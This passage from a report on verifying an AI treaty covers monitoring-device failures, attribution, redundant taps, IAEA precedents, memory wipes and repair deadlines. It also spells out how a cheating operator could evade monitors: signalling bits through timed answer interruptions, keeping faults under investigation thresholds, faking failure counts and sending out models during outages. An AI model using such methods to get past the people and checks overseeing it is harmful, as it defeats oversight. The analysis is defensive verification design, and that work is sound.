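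Browser makers eventually changed how they check for revocations. Chrome began sending users a list of important revocations through its update system. To hide a revocation, an attacker now had to block updates continuously from the time of the revocation, instead of blocking one check during the attack. Recent versions of the list contain only about 35,000 of the four million revocations in force, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. In 2025 Mozilla gave Firefox a compressed list of all of them, which the browser stores and updates every 12 hours. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* sets hard-fail as the aim wherever possible, which is easier to achieve when the browser already has the list.

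Let's Encrypt, a large certificate issuer, turned off its live checking service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each check showed the issuer which site a person was visiting. The shutdown therefore isn't much evidence for Langley's security argument, though it ended one of the largest soft-fail systems, which had handled about 340 billion requests a month.

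The browser makers' experience suggests that a treaty should rely on evidence that an operator would have to suppress for a long time. Recorders that store their hashes and resend them would provide such evidence. Langley also suggested certificates that expire within days unless the issuer renews them. A permit to run a data center could expire in the same way if evidence stopped arriving, which would be a fail-closed rule with a delay.

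Langley found one good use for soft-fail. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually can't block the victim's internet connection, so a soft-fail check on the program's signature still makes the attack harder. By the same reasoning, a fail-open sensor is reasonably safe if the likely cheat can't get at it. Under a treaty, the likely cheat owns the building, so a fail-open sensor depends heavily on guards, seals and cameras.

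### Excusing or punishing every fault

In the system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya calls the difficulty of finding the cause of a discrepancy the attribution problem. When a record doesn't match its hash, the operator may have altered the record, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a memory chip, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. The mismatch looks the same whichever happened. If the verifier accepts every claim of a malfunction, a cheating operator has little to fear, but if it treats every malfunction as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

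An operator's claim that a cosmic ray caused a failure is relatively easy to test. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of passing memory errors, the kind a cosmic ray can cause. One puts the rate at up to 1 error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other at up to 30. The imaginary site's 300 taps run for a combined 2.6 million hours or so a year. Even at the higher rate, the whole site would have one such error in about 13 years, or somewhat more often if each tap contains several memory chips. Inspectors would therefore have reason to question an operator that blamed cosmic rays twice in one year.

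Deterrence doesn't require the verifier to be right every time. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. This is a party that is willing to cheat but wants to stay hidden. The verifier deters it if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detecting the cheating, *C* is what detection costs the cheat, and *G* is what the cheat expects to gain.

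For faulty equipment, *p* has to be the chance that the verifier both notices the fault and can show who caused it. Suppose the gain is $441 million, the earlier estimate of the cost of developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B in secret elsewhere. If the verifier can prove the operator's guilt 90 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed $490 million. If it notices every fault but can prove the cause of only one deliberate fault in ten, the penalty has to exceed $4.4 billion. The condition also assumes that some penalty is large enough, but perhaps none would deter a government that expected a lead in AI to decide a war.

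Repeated attempts help the verifier, because a covert adversary has to stay hidden every time. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once in ten attempts is 65 percent. But Cankaya notes that an attacker can practice in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment and use only the methods that have worked reliably. Ten attempts with a well-rehearsed method could carry much less risk.

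Accusing operators on suspicion would mostly hurt honest ones. If one site in ten has a single deliberate failure in a year and every site has 26 accidental ones, there are 260 accidents for every deliberate failure. A test that flagged 95 percent of deliberate failures and only 5 percent of accidents would still flag 13 accidents for every deliberate failure that occurred, so about 93 percent of the accusations would be false.

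A treaty can settle some cases by rule. In Cankaya's design, an operator that can't produce the data behind a challenged hash fails the challenge, whatever the reason. That seems fair for data that only the operator stores, but it would be unfair for a dead tap, which the verifier may have built. Cankaya therefore wants an investigation where the cause is unclear. The parties would first test the system to learn which false alarms are common. They would also agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the steps.

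Baker and colleagues suggest responses that begin with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation of the suspicious site. If the evidence stays ambiguous, the enforcing parties could apply part of a penalty, or apply the full penalty with some probability. A long series of convenient "accidents" would then carry a large expected penalty, even if no single one could be proved deliberate. This would also punish honest operators for bad luck, so it would be fairer to penalize only failures beyond the number both sides expect.

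### Messages hidden in failures

A failure can help a cheat even if the monitoring keeps working, because the failure itself can carry a message. Suppose an operator wants to send a secret result past a working gateway to an accomplice posing as a customer. They could agree beforehand that the point where an answer breaks off stands for a number. If an answer can run to 8,000 tokens, it has 8,000 possible stopping points, so each interrupted answer can carry at most log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits.

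Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could send about 1 kilobit a day this way without exceeding the normal failure rate. The whole site normally has 96 chip failures a day (one for every 50,000 chip-hours), and at 13 bits each, they could carry about 1,250 bits before rounding. Copying out a 1-terabyte model at 1,250 bits a day would take more than 17 million years, but a 256-bit encryption key would need only 20 failures, or about five hours.

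The figure could be too high or too low. It assumes that every chip is busy serving customers, and it uses a failure rate from training because Cankaya and colleagues found none for inference. But it counts only the information conveyed by where an answer stops. If the accomplice could watch a million answers, the choice of which one to interrupt would convey another 20 bits.

One suggested defense is to search the hashed traffic for suspicious failure rates, but this might not be enough. The operator could secretly rerun the answers that real faults had interrupted and fake 96 interruptions in their place, leaving the daily total unchanged. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the gateway could interrupt some answers itself, in a way that outsiders can't distinguish from real failures. The accomplice would then receive a message full of random errors. Honest customers would also lose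 some of their answers, which the operator might consider a large loss for blocking a kilobit a day.

A dishonest verifier can use failures in the same way. In the sealed checking facility, the verifier's computer has access to the operator's secrets, but nothing may leave until both sides' computers produce the same verdict. The verifier could rig its computer to give a wrong verdict whenever the model being checked has more than a trillion parameters. If the model is that large, the verdicts differ, none is released, and the verifier learns one bit about the model.

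Cankaya's agreed fault budget is meant to limit such leaks, since exceeding it would raise suspicion, but Cankaya doesn't propose a number. The budget has to be higher than the accidental fault rate, or uncompromised equipment will exceed it, but a compromised device can use the whole budget to leak information. If the budget were 40 faults a year and the device had no accidental faults, it could leak 40 bits a year, enough for a 256-bit key in a little over six years. This assumes that verdicts come out only at fixed times, because the timing of a fault can reveal more than the fault itself. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter in the checking facility, where the verifier's computers handle model weights and customers' data. The budget there should probably be much smaller than for taps that receive only part of the traffic.

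### Counting failures

The parties can also check whether a site has had more failures than chance would explain. If accidents are independent and happen at a steady average rate, their number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* accidents is

λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

The imaginary site would have 26 tap outages in an average year. Suppose it has 40. The probability of 40 or more is 0.0064, so an honest site would have a year this bad about once in 155 years, which is rare enough to justify an investigation.

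It would not prove sabotage, partly because the expected number of outages, 26, assumes a failure rate that could easily be wrong. At the rate observed for Microsoft's switches, the site should expect 31.

| Outages in a year | Chance of at least this many if the site expects 26 | Chance if the site expects 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 45% | 79% |
| 30 | 24% | 60% |
| 35 | 5.3% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.64% | 6.8% |
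| 45 | 0.04% | 1.1% |

With 31 expected, a year with 40 outages would come along about once in 15 years.

A short trial wouldn't settle which rate is right. In three months, 300 taps would have six or seven failures, give or take two or three, so the estimated rate could easily be off by 40 percent. Ten such sites would have about 263 failures in a year, give or take 16, which reduces the error to about 6 percent. The parties should also pool data from identical taps in both countries, because if they relied on a trial at one operator's site, that operator could cause extra failures during the trial to make later ones look normal.

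The number of sites matters as well. If the treaty covered 100 honest sites of this size, there would be a 48 percent chance that at least one had 40 or more outages in a given year. A verifier that looked only at the worst site would see an alarming number of outages roughly every other year.

Accidents also aren't independent. One tripped breaker that took down 14 taps would account for the difference between 26 and 40. The test should therefore count separate events, so that a blackout counts once however many taps it disables.

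An operator that knows the threshold can stay below it. If inspectors investigate at 40 outages, an operator that causes five will reach 40 only if it also has at least 35 accidental ones, and the chance of that is 5.3 percent. A single deliberate outage would not stand out, because it might raise the year's total from 26 to 27, and an honest site would have 27 or more in nearly half of all years. If the tap fails open on a link to the outside world, that one outage gives the operator more than enough time to send out a trained model.

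### Timing, location and physical cause

To judge a single gap, the verifier has to look at its circumstances, most obviously its timing. Suppose the operator declares that it will finish four large training runs this year, and that the day after each one would be the best time to move a model out secretly. With 26 accidental outages, each equally likely to fall on any day of the year, there is a 25 percent chance that at least one falls on one of those four days, so one such outage is weak evidence that someone caused it. Two would happen by chance in about 3 percent of years, and three in about 0.3 percent.

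The verifier has to choose the suspicious days before it knows when the outages happened. Almost any date looks significant afterwards, because a large AI company always has a model nearly finished or an announcement coming up. The verifier's own calendar is worth checking too. For example, the operator should be suspicious if a fail-closed tap breaks just before a competitor's product launch.

The location of failures can also be informative. If the 300 taps are divided equally among ten rooms, each room should have two or three of the year's 26 failures. The chance that some room has nine or more is about 0.6 percent. But a faulty air conditioner or a bad batch of taps could produce the same cluster, so inspectors can use it to decide where to look but not to assign blame. Comparing a failed tap with the equipment around it may be more informative. If the tap and the network switch next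 to it share a power supply, a surge that destroys the tap should also leave marks on the switch. Inspectors should investigate why if only the treaty device failed.

The broken device's restart counter, voltage record and enclosure seals may show whether it overheated, lost power or someone opened it. Engineers can also take it apart and try to reproduce the fault on an identical unit. Both sides need to be present for this work, because each could plant or remove evidence. If the operator keeps the device until inspectors arrive, its condition proves much less.

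These clues are most useful in combination. In the earlier example, accidents outnumbered deliberate failures by 260 to 1. If the timing of a gap is 20 times more likely with a deliberate failure than with an accident, the odds fall to 13 to 1 in favor of an accident. A second, independent clue of the same strength would shift the odds to about 3 to 2 in favor of a deliberate failure, which would justify a serious investigation but not a public accusation.

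A missing explanation is not strong evidence of guilt. The IAEA cameras whose dates changed on their own puzzled engineers for months, although nobody had tampered with them. Inspectors could also mistake a deliberate failure for an accident, because an operator that has practiced on copies of the equipment may know what a convincing accident looks like.

### The cameras at Karaj

In 2021, the IAEA had a dispute of this kind with Iran over a workshop near Karaj that made parts for uranium centrifuges. Iran had stopped letting inspectors into the workshop in February, but four IAEA cameras kept recording there. Iran was to hand over the recordings if the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force.

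On 23 June an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blames on Israel, damaged the workshop. Iran removed the cameras and didn't show them to inspectors until 4 September, 73 days after the attack. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that one camera was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from the remains.

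Iran maintained that the attack had destroyed the records. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, doubted this, telling reporters in December, "It's very strange that it disappears," according to Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished*. Iran had written in October that it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Grossi rejected the idea and offered to let Iranian experts examine the cameras with IAEA officials present.

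The physical evidence fits more than one explanation. An explosion that wrecks one camera and damages another could plausibly destroy a recording unit too, and the missing unit belonged to the worst-hit camera. But destroyed equipment normally leaves fragments, and Iran had held the remains for more than two months. Nobody outside Iran could tell whether the unit was already missing when Iran collected the remains.

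Meanwhile the workshop could run unobserved. The IAEA asked Iran not to resume production until new cameras were working, which amounted to a fail-closed rule, but the agency could not enforce it. On 26 September Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop, according to another IAEA report under the same title. Masterson (2022), in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that production had resumed in August and that Iran had since made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. The gap in monitoring also led to speculation that Iran was diverting equipment from the site.

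The two sides did settle the question of access in an agreement of 15 December, set out in a further IAEA report. The agency would give Iranian security officials a sample camera to analyze in the presence of inspectors, and would install new cameras at Karaj by the end of the month. Masterson reports that the agency installed them on schedule. The new cameras had little time to record there, because in January Iran decided to move the work to Esfahan. The IAEA sealed the machines at Karaj, removed its cameras and set up others at the new site.

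The agreement didn't cover the missing recording unit. A Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut International described the footage as still missing in January 2022, and the IAEA doesn't appear to have announced since that anyone found it. Grossi had hoped the new cameras would help inspectors reconstruct what happened at the workshop during the gap. Nobody has publicly established whether the attack destroyed the unit or someone removed it afterwards.

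## Covering a gap and restoring knowledge afterwards

A second recording of the Karaj workshop, stored elsewhere, might have settled the dispute over the missing one. In an AI facility, two taps on the same link would give similar protection. If one breaks, the other still records the traffic that the fault could have hidden, whether or not anyone finds out who caused it.

### Two taps on every link

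Suppose that each of the 300 taps in the imaginary facility has a twin that records the same link. Each tap is out of action for a fraction 0.00024 of the time, so if the twins fail independently, the unrecorded time on all the links in a year is:

300 × 8,760 × 0.00024² ≈ 0.15 hours

That averages nine minutes a year, compared with 631 hours for single taps. The second tap would typically fail halfway through the repair of the first, so the site would have a 12-hour gap about once in 79 years rather than a short gap every year.

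Both taps have to run all the time to achieve this. Suppose the second tap were an idle spare that technicians tested every three months, and that it broke as often as a working tap. A broken spare would go unnoticed for six weeks on average, so about 1.1 percent of spares would be broken at any moment. The unrecorded time would rise from nine minutes to about seven hours a year.

Twin taps are harder to fit inside the compute fabric because each passive splitter takes light from the link. On the 100-meter link from the earlier example, one 90/10 splitter left 0.8 decibels to spare, and a second would use up nearly all of that. Two 95/5 splitters would leave about 0.5 decibels, which is at the limit. The links to the outside should get twins first, since a gap there does more harm than one in the fabric.

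### Failures that disable both taps

The nine-minute figure also depends on the two taps never failing for the same reason. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a power cut or a software fault, disables several devices at once. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fixed share of each device's failures also disables the other device. If that share is 5 percent, the unrecorded time is about 5 percent of 631 hours, or 32 hours a year.

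| Share of failures that disable both taps | Unrecorded time in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 9 minutes |
| 1% | 6.5 hours |
| 5% | 32 hours |
| 10% | 63 hours |
| 28% | 177 hours |

The last row uses the share of Microsoft's switch failures caused by unplanned power loss to show roughly what would happen if both taps ran on the same supply. A third identical tap wouldn't help much, because an event that disables two will probably disable all three.

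Faster repairs help. At 5 percent, the site would have about four shared failures every three years, each lasting a day. If technicians kept spares on site that both parties had already inspected, and could fit one in an hour, the 32 hours a year would fall to 1.3. An hour is still long enough to send a 1-terabyte model over an outside link 45 times, so an outside link should close when both of its taps have failed.

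None of these percentages applies to sabotage. An operator who wants a gap will look for whatever the two taps have in common.

### What makes two taps independent

Separate power is the easiest part to arrange. Each tap needs its own power supply and battery, preferably on different circuits. The cables that carry hashes to the verifier should also leave the building by different routes, or one digger could cut both.

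Making sure that two taps have different weaknesses is harder. Taps from one factory can share a bad batch of parts, and two manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same software library. Cankaya proposes building taps from several very simple devices, each from a different supply chain, which compute the same hashes and check each other's results. For the sealed checking facility, Cankaya wants at least three computers that share as little code as possible, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The devices can differ inside because only their outputs have to match.

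When a pair of taps comes from different manufacturers, each side might supply one. If the verifier's tap then breaks, the only remaining record comes from the operator's tap, which the verifier has little reason to trust. To avoid this, the verifier would need two taps of its own, from different domestic suppliers, or one of its own and one from a third country that both sides trust.

Aircraft and railways have long used redundant computers, but mostly to handle accidental failures. Engineers have less experience using different designs to resist an attacker. Cankaya describes SAFER PATH, a research system that was supposed to get its security from physically different processors, but whose prototype had 30 identical cores on a single chip.

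The IAEA's digital cameras show the risk of relying on a backup of the same design. According to Pepper and colleagues, the cameras failed only once in 170 unit-months of field testing between 1996 and 1998. That is about one failure in 124,000 hours, slightly better than the assumption for the taps, and it would have made two cameras side by side look extremely safe. The IAEA then installed more than 200 units built around the same camera module, some of them in places where neutrons corrupted their data. A second camera would have been prone to the same fault. Finding and fixing the problem cost the US support program more than $500,000, on top of what it spent on independent tests.

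### How nuclear inspectors cover a failure

Besides pairing seals with cameras, the IAEA often pairs two kinds of seal. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes a fiber-optic seal called COBRA. Closing the seal randomly cuts some of the fibers in its cable, creating a light pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare later. The agency uses about 2,000 of these seals a year, usually with a metal seal that has unique marks on the inside. Inspectors can check the COBRA seal on the spot, but they take the metal one back to headquarters. If one seal breaks or gives an unclear result, they still have the other.

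Different sensors can also cover successive stages of the same operation. When a power plant moves spent fuel into storage, a battery-powered neutron detector travels on the transport cask. At the storage site, gamma detectors and cameras then monitor the fuel while workers load it into a silo. The IAEA still pairs devices in this way. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency had approved a dual system of containment and surveillance for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

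The cameras run for long periods on batteries, partly because they take still pictures instead of filming. Fournier gives intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, depending on how quickly someone could move the material. A tap on an outside link can't save power by sampling at intervals, because a model could be sent out in 80 seconds, between two samples.

Inspectors expect this equipment to last until their next visit. Richter, in *Containment and Surveillance*, gives the example of a device that has to work without failure during an inspector's three-month absence. One tap from the imaginary facility would have a 98 percent chance of doing so, but the chance that all 300 would is about 1 in 700. If each link had two taps that failed independently, and none were repaired, there would be an 87 percent chance that every link still had at least one working tap after three months.

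Another treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, sets its requirement as a percentage. Each station in its worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions must deliver data for 95 to 98 percent of the time, depending on its type, according to the CTBTO (2015), which runs the network. The requirement for the communications system is 99.5 percent. A station that just meets the 98 percent requirement can send no data for 175 hours a year. That is tolerable for explosions because several stations will usually detect the same one. A tap may be the only device that records a file leaving a data center, so an AI treaty with the same 98 percent requirement would allow each outside link to go unrecorded for a week every year. Even without twins, each of the imaginary taps is out for only about two hours a year.

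### Weighing the material again

If both a seal and a camera fail, inspectors lose what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to a monitored item. They can often recover by measuring the material again. The IAEA's equipment handbook treats measurement as the basic method of verification, and cameras and seals as a backup that reduces how often inspectors have to repeat it.

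The measurements come in three levels of precision. Inspectors first count the items to see whether any are missing. To find out whether someone has removed part of an item, they weigh it or measure its radiation, methods accurate to a few percent. Laboratory analysis of samples is typically accurate to better than 1 percent and can reveal small thefts spread over a long time.

Re-measurement is not always practical, even for nuclear material. Richter points out that much of this material now sits in heavily shielded pipes or in thick casks not meant to be opened for routine checks, so inspectors now rely more on cameras and seals. Re-measurement also requires access. A document before the agency's board, IAEA (2026), noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's previously declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, and that this verification was "long overdue" by normal standards.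 The director general's statement to the board in June, IAEA (2026), reported that the agency had stopped all verification on the ground in Iran in February.

### Why this works badly for computing

If someone removes 25 kilograms of uranium while the cameras are off, the next measurement should come up about 25 kilograms short. Secret computing leaves no such shortage, because the chips are all still there and the electricity has turned into heat. An operator that sends out a copy of a model still has the original, so inspectors could examine every file and find nothing missing. Even if they learned about the copy, they couldn't undo the transfer, because the recipient could have made more copies.

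Another advantage for nuclear inspectors is that they can detect undeclared activities by wiping surfaces for minute traces of material. Computers may leave traces too, such as deleted files and old logs, but the operator controls the machines and can overwrite the traces.

Chip time is the closest equivalent to a quantity of uranium. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting," in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets the verifier check the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Suppose nobody could observe any of the 200,000 chips for 24 hours, which amounts to 4.8 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 14 percent of the total. The operator would therefore have to account for about 86 percent of its chip time to rule out such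 a run.

To rule out a secret run of 10^22 operations, the facility would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of its computing capacity during the gap. That is probably unrealistic, since chips spend some time idle or waiting for data. Accounting can therefore exclude a large secret job after a day-long gap, but probably not a small one.

### What inspectors could still check

Most of the remaining checks require inspectors in the building. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. The same applies when the technology exists but has broken. The value of each check depends heavily on where the gap was.

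| Check | After a gap on an outside link | After a gap inside the compute fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Other taps on the same path | What passed through them | Whether a result left the building |
| The operator's records | The operator's account of what it sent | How much chip time declared work used |
| Power and cooling data | Very little, as sending a file uses little power | Whether the chips were busy, and perhaps with what |
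| Chip inventory | Whether anyone removed chips | Whether anyone removed chips |
| Memory wipe | Nothing, and it can't recall a copy | Nothing, but it can destroy a secret result |
| Staff interviews | Who handled the tap | Who ran the job |

#### Other taps and the operator's records

The best source is another tap on the same path, if there was one. Cankaya suggests drawing the monitored boundary around groups as small as a few hundred chips. If a site had taps at those boundaries and at its outer edge, a file leaving the site would pass two taps. The second tap's hashes would cover most of what the first missed, except for traffic that stayed inside the building. The hashes would be comparable only if both taps grouped packets the same way. This overlap is worth designing for, but no one can rely on it yet because taps for AI are still at the pilot stage.

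The operator's own records are weaker evidence when there are no hashes from a tap to check them against. The operator could make them more credible by hashing its logs every hour during the gap and sending the hashes to the verifier. It could still lie, but it would have to decide what to falsify within the hour, before it knew what other evidence the inspectors would find.

Training records are easier to test than most. Suppose the verifier holds a hash of a declared job's checkpoint from just before the gap and another from just after. Inspectors can pick some of the training steps between them, rerun those steps in the sealed checking facility and see whether they lead from one checkpoint toward the other. If they do, the operator performed that work, and inspectors can estimate how much chip time it needed. The check isn't conclusive, because the operator might have done part of the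 work before the gap and held back the results.

Rerunning AI work exactly is difficult because small changes in the order of additions alter the rounding. Cankaya has reproduced these rounding effects for Qwen3 4B, a fairly small language model, but the proof of concept isn't optimized for speed. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, how to detect code and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial rerun while hiding something else.

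#### Power and cooling data

If the taps failed but the power sensors kept working, inspectors can use the sensors' recordings to check whether the chips behaved as the operator claims. Kimpson's detector does this by comparing a chip's supply current with recordings of permitted work. In tests based on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. If a power reading is missing, inspectors may be able to reconstruct it from the other meters.

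That is the strongest test result for any check in the table, but the conditions were narrow. The AI workloads all used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat the detector. Kimpson also cites two earlier detectors that had learned from examples of training. Both did well against most disguises, but on disguises that weren't in their examples, detection fell to 43 percent for one detector and to between 48 and 88 percent for the other.

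The verifier needs recordings of permitted work from before the gap. If these leave out something the operator legitimately does, the detector will probably flag it as suspicious. When Kimpson left all idle periods out of the recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. An alarm during a gap could therefore mean that the operator was training a secret model or just doing something the inspectors had never recorded.

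#### Chip inventory

Counting chips is the check most like counting fuel rods, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately if governments let them in. They could check a random sample instead of all 200,000 chips. If 1 percent were missing, checking 300 serial numbers would give them a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If 0.1 percent, or 200 chips, were missing, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This assumes that the operator can't move chips around ahead of the inspectors or forge the serial numbers.

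An inventory would show whether someone had used the gap to take hardware to a secret site, but not what the remaining chips had done. It could also miss a stolen model, which fits on a single disk, so inspectors would have to account for storage as well.

#### Memory challenges and wipes

The memory challenges suggested earlier for testing taps could also show whether a declared model is still in place after the gap, but they can't rule out that the operator has copied it. Memory that should be empty is a separate problem, because it might hold a secret model.

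A memory wipe deals with that by filling all the available space with data the verifier chooses. Amodo, the firm running the tap pilot, has begun testing the idea. As samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, explains, the procedure has two stages:

1. **Fill.** The verifier sends a short starting number. From this, the machine calculates a long series of values, each dependent on earlier ones, and writes them into every available part of its memory.
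2. **Challenge.** The verifier asks for the values at random positions and allows very little time for each answer.

A machine that had kept a secret file would not have room for all the values, and it would take too long to recalculate the missing ones. In Amodo's example, the processor could perform 40,900 hashes within the one-millisecond limit, but recalculating a value would take at least 65,536.

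In a test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the method filled more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory, as well as an attached disk. From measurements on larger hardware, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of a server tray with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. A 1-terabyte disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that pace, the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than a day.

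The whole site would have to stop at the same time, because otherwise an operator could move the secret file between machines before the wipe. If wiping the imaginary facility took as long as wiping a GB200 tray, clearing only the working memory would cost about $390,000 in lost rental value. Including the disks would raise the cost to more than $13 million. Wiping only the memory would do little by itself, since a disk is the obvious place to keep a secret model. The operator would also have to store its legitimate models elsewhere during the wipe, and inspectors would have to make sure that nothing else was stored with them.

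Even a full wipe would miss some memory, because the software that carries it out needs memory to run. Amodo hopes to keep the unwiped memory below about 1 gigabyte per server. The imaginary facility would have 25,000 servers with eight chips each, so the total could reach about 25 terabytes, enough to hold 25 copies of a 1-terabyte model split across servers. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

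A wipe provides no information about what happened during the gap, but it is useful if the taps on the outside links kept working while the fabric was unobserved. In that case, a secretly trained model would probably still be in the building, and the wipe would delete it. If an outside link was open and unrecorded, someone may already have sent the model out.

A related method could help while a gap is still open. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving chips large, timed calculations that occupy both their arithmetic units and their memory. A chip busy with secret work would return its results late, and a slower or more distant computer would struggle to return them on time in its place. Because a chip that spends all its time on these calculations can't serve customers either, the method suits chips that are supposed to be idle, such as those an operator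 has agreed to stop until a repair is complete.

#### Staff interviews

Interviews need no new equipment. Inspectors could ask each technician on duty separately who entered the room, what they touched and what work was running, then compare the answers with each other and with the door records. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure. They consider interviews simple to arrange, but think their value depends on how well accomplices can lie. They add that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

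The number of accomplices also matters. One electrician can trip a breaker, but training and using a secret model would probably take a team. If each person who knew had an independent 5 percent chance of revealing the truth, inspectors would have a 5 percent chance of learning it from the electrician and a 64 percent chance of learning it from a team of 20. However, the team's members may not act independently. If they all believe in the project or fear the same government, interviewing 20 of them may not be much better than interviewing one.

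## Setting time limits, consequences and acceptance tests

A treaty should limit in advance how long each monitoring gap may last, because inspectors can recover little of the missing information after some gaps. As a middle course between running indefinitely and stopping at once, a facility could run normally for a fixed period after a monitoring device fails, then continue with restrictions, and stop only if the device is still broken at a later deadline.

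### Run on, restrict, stop

The length of the first period depends on the quickest violation that the dead device could hide. If that violation takes a time *V*, and the verifier needs a time *D* to notice the fault and get somebody to act, the facility can run on for at most

*G* = *V* / *s* − *D*

where *s* is a safety factor, since *V* is only an estimate. If a repair takes less than *G*, the facility can work normally until the device is back. If it takes longer, the operator has to make the violation slower, for example by limiting the speed of the link. If that doesn't help enough, the link has to close.

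On a 100-gigabit link to the outside world, copying out a 1-terabyte model takes 80 seconds. With a safety factor of 2 and ten minutes for people to respond, *G* is −560 seconds, so no human procedure is fast enough. If the link were slowed to 10 megabits a second, copying would take nine days, much longer than a 24-hour repair. But the slow link could still carry 108 gigabytes during the repair, enough for a complete smaller model, and customers would get almost no service. An outside link should therefore close when its traffic is not being recorded.

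Restrictions make more sense inside the compute fabric. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* proposes a cap of 1 megabyte a second between servers, based on experiments with two servers and four Nvidia A100 chips. Training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions used about 10 kilobytes a second and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. Under such a cap, an operator could keep serving customers but couldn't train a large model across many servers.

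The experimenters also tried DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges results much less often. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it cut the total traffic of a training run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would take 28 hours to send under the cap. A single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 15 days.

The cap has other weaknesses. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the cap, so the operator would need an exception. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, is mostly inference and might fit under the cap. The prototype ran as software on the operator's machines, where the operator could fake the readings. A treaty would need a separate hardware limiter that keeps working when the tap fails.

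Each link also needs a yearly limit. Otherwise, an operator allowed eight hours per fault could cause an eight-hour fault every night.

### Broken trackers on trucks and fishing boats

Regulators in other industries let work continue when a monitor fails. The European Union requires many trucks to carry a tachograph, which records speed and driving time. Its consolidated rules (European Union, 2024) require the company to repair a broken tachograph as soon as circumstances permit. If the truck can't return to base within a week, the company must have the tachograph repaired on the road. Meanwhile, the driver writes down the missing hours by hand and signs the record. National authorities must be able to ban the truck from use if the company doesn't make the repair.

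The same law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), separates an "event", which may result from attempted fraud, from a "fault", which may result from a malfunction. A treaty tap could sort its alarms the same way, recording an opened enclosure as an event and a failed self-test as a fault. The label would only help inspectors decide what to investigate first.

The EU has a similar rule for the trackers that report fishing boats' positions. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, the master of an EU boat with a broken tracker must report its position at least every four hours. A master who fails to do so must send the data immediately or return to port. Once in port, the boat can't leave again until the authorities confirm that the tracker works. The only exceptions are leaving for a repair and, in exceptional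 cases, leaving when the repair is late. An earlier EU rule for deep-sea fishing, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2347/2002* (2002), required reports every two hours.

The port rule is worth copying because it stops the boat when stopping causes little disruption. An AI operator with a broken tap could similarly finish the current stage of a job but not start a new one. That stage would need a fixed end, such as the next checkpoint, since a training run can last much longer than a fishing trip.

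Handwritten records and position reports would be harder to adopt at an AI facility. An inspector can check a reported position by looking for the boat, but has no similar way to check an operator's account of what crossed a link while it wasn't being recorded. These rules also depend on a government's power to keep a truck off the road, and a verifier can't force a rival state to switch off a data center.

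### Charging for missing hours

US power plants have a different incentive to repair their monitors. Most plants that burn fossil fuels must measure their emissions continuously, and when a monitor fails, the plant must estimate emissions for the missing hours. The less reliable the monitor has been, the higher the estimates must be. The table shows the sulfur dioxide values from *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

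| Share of time the monitor has worked | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 recorded hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 recorded hours | The same |
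| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

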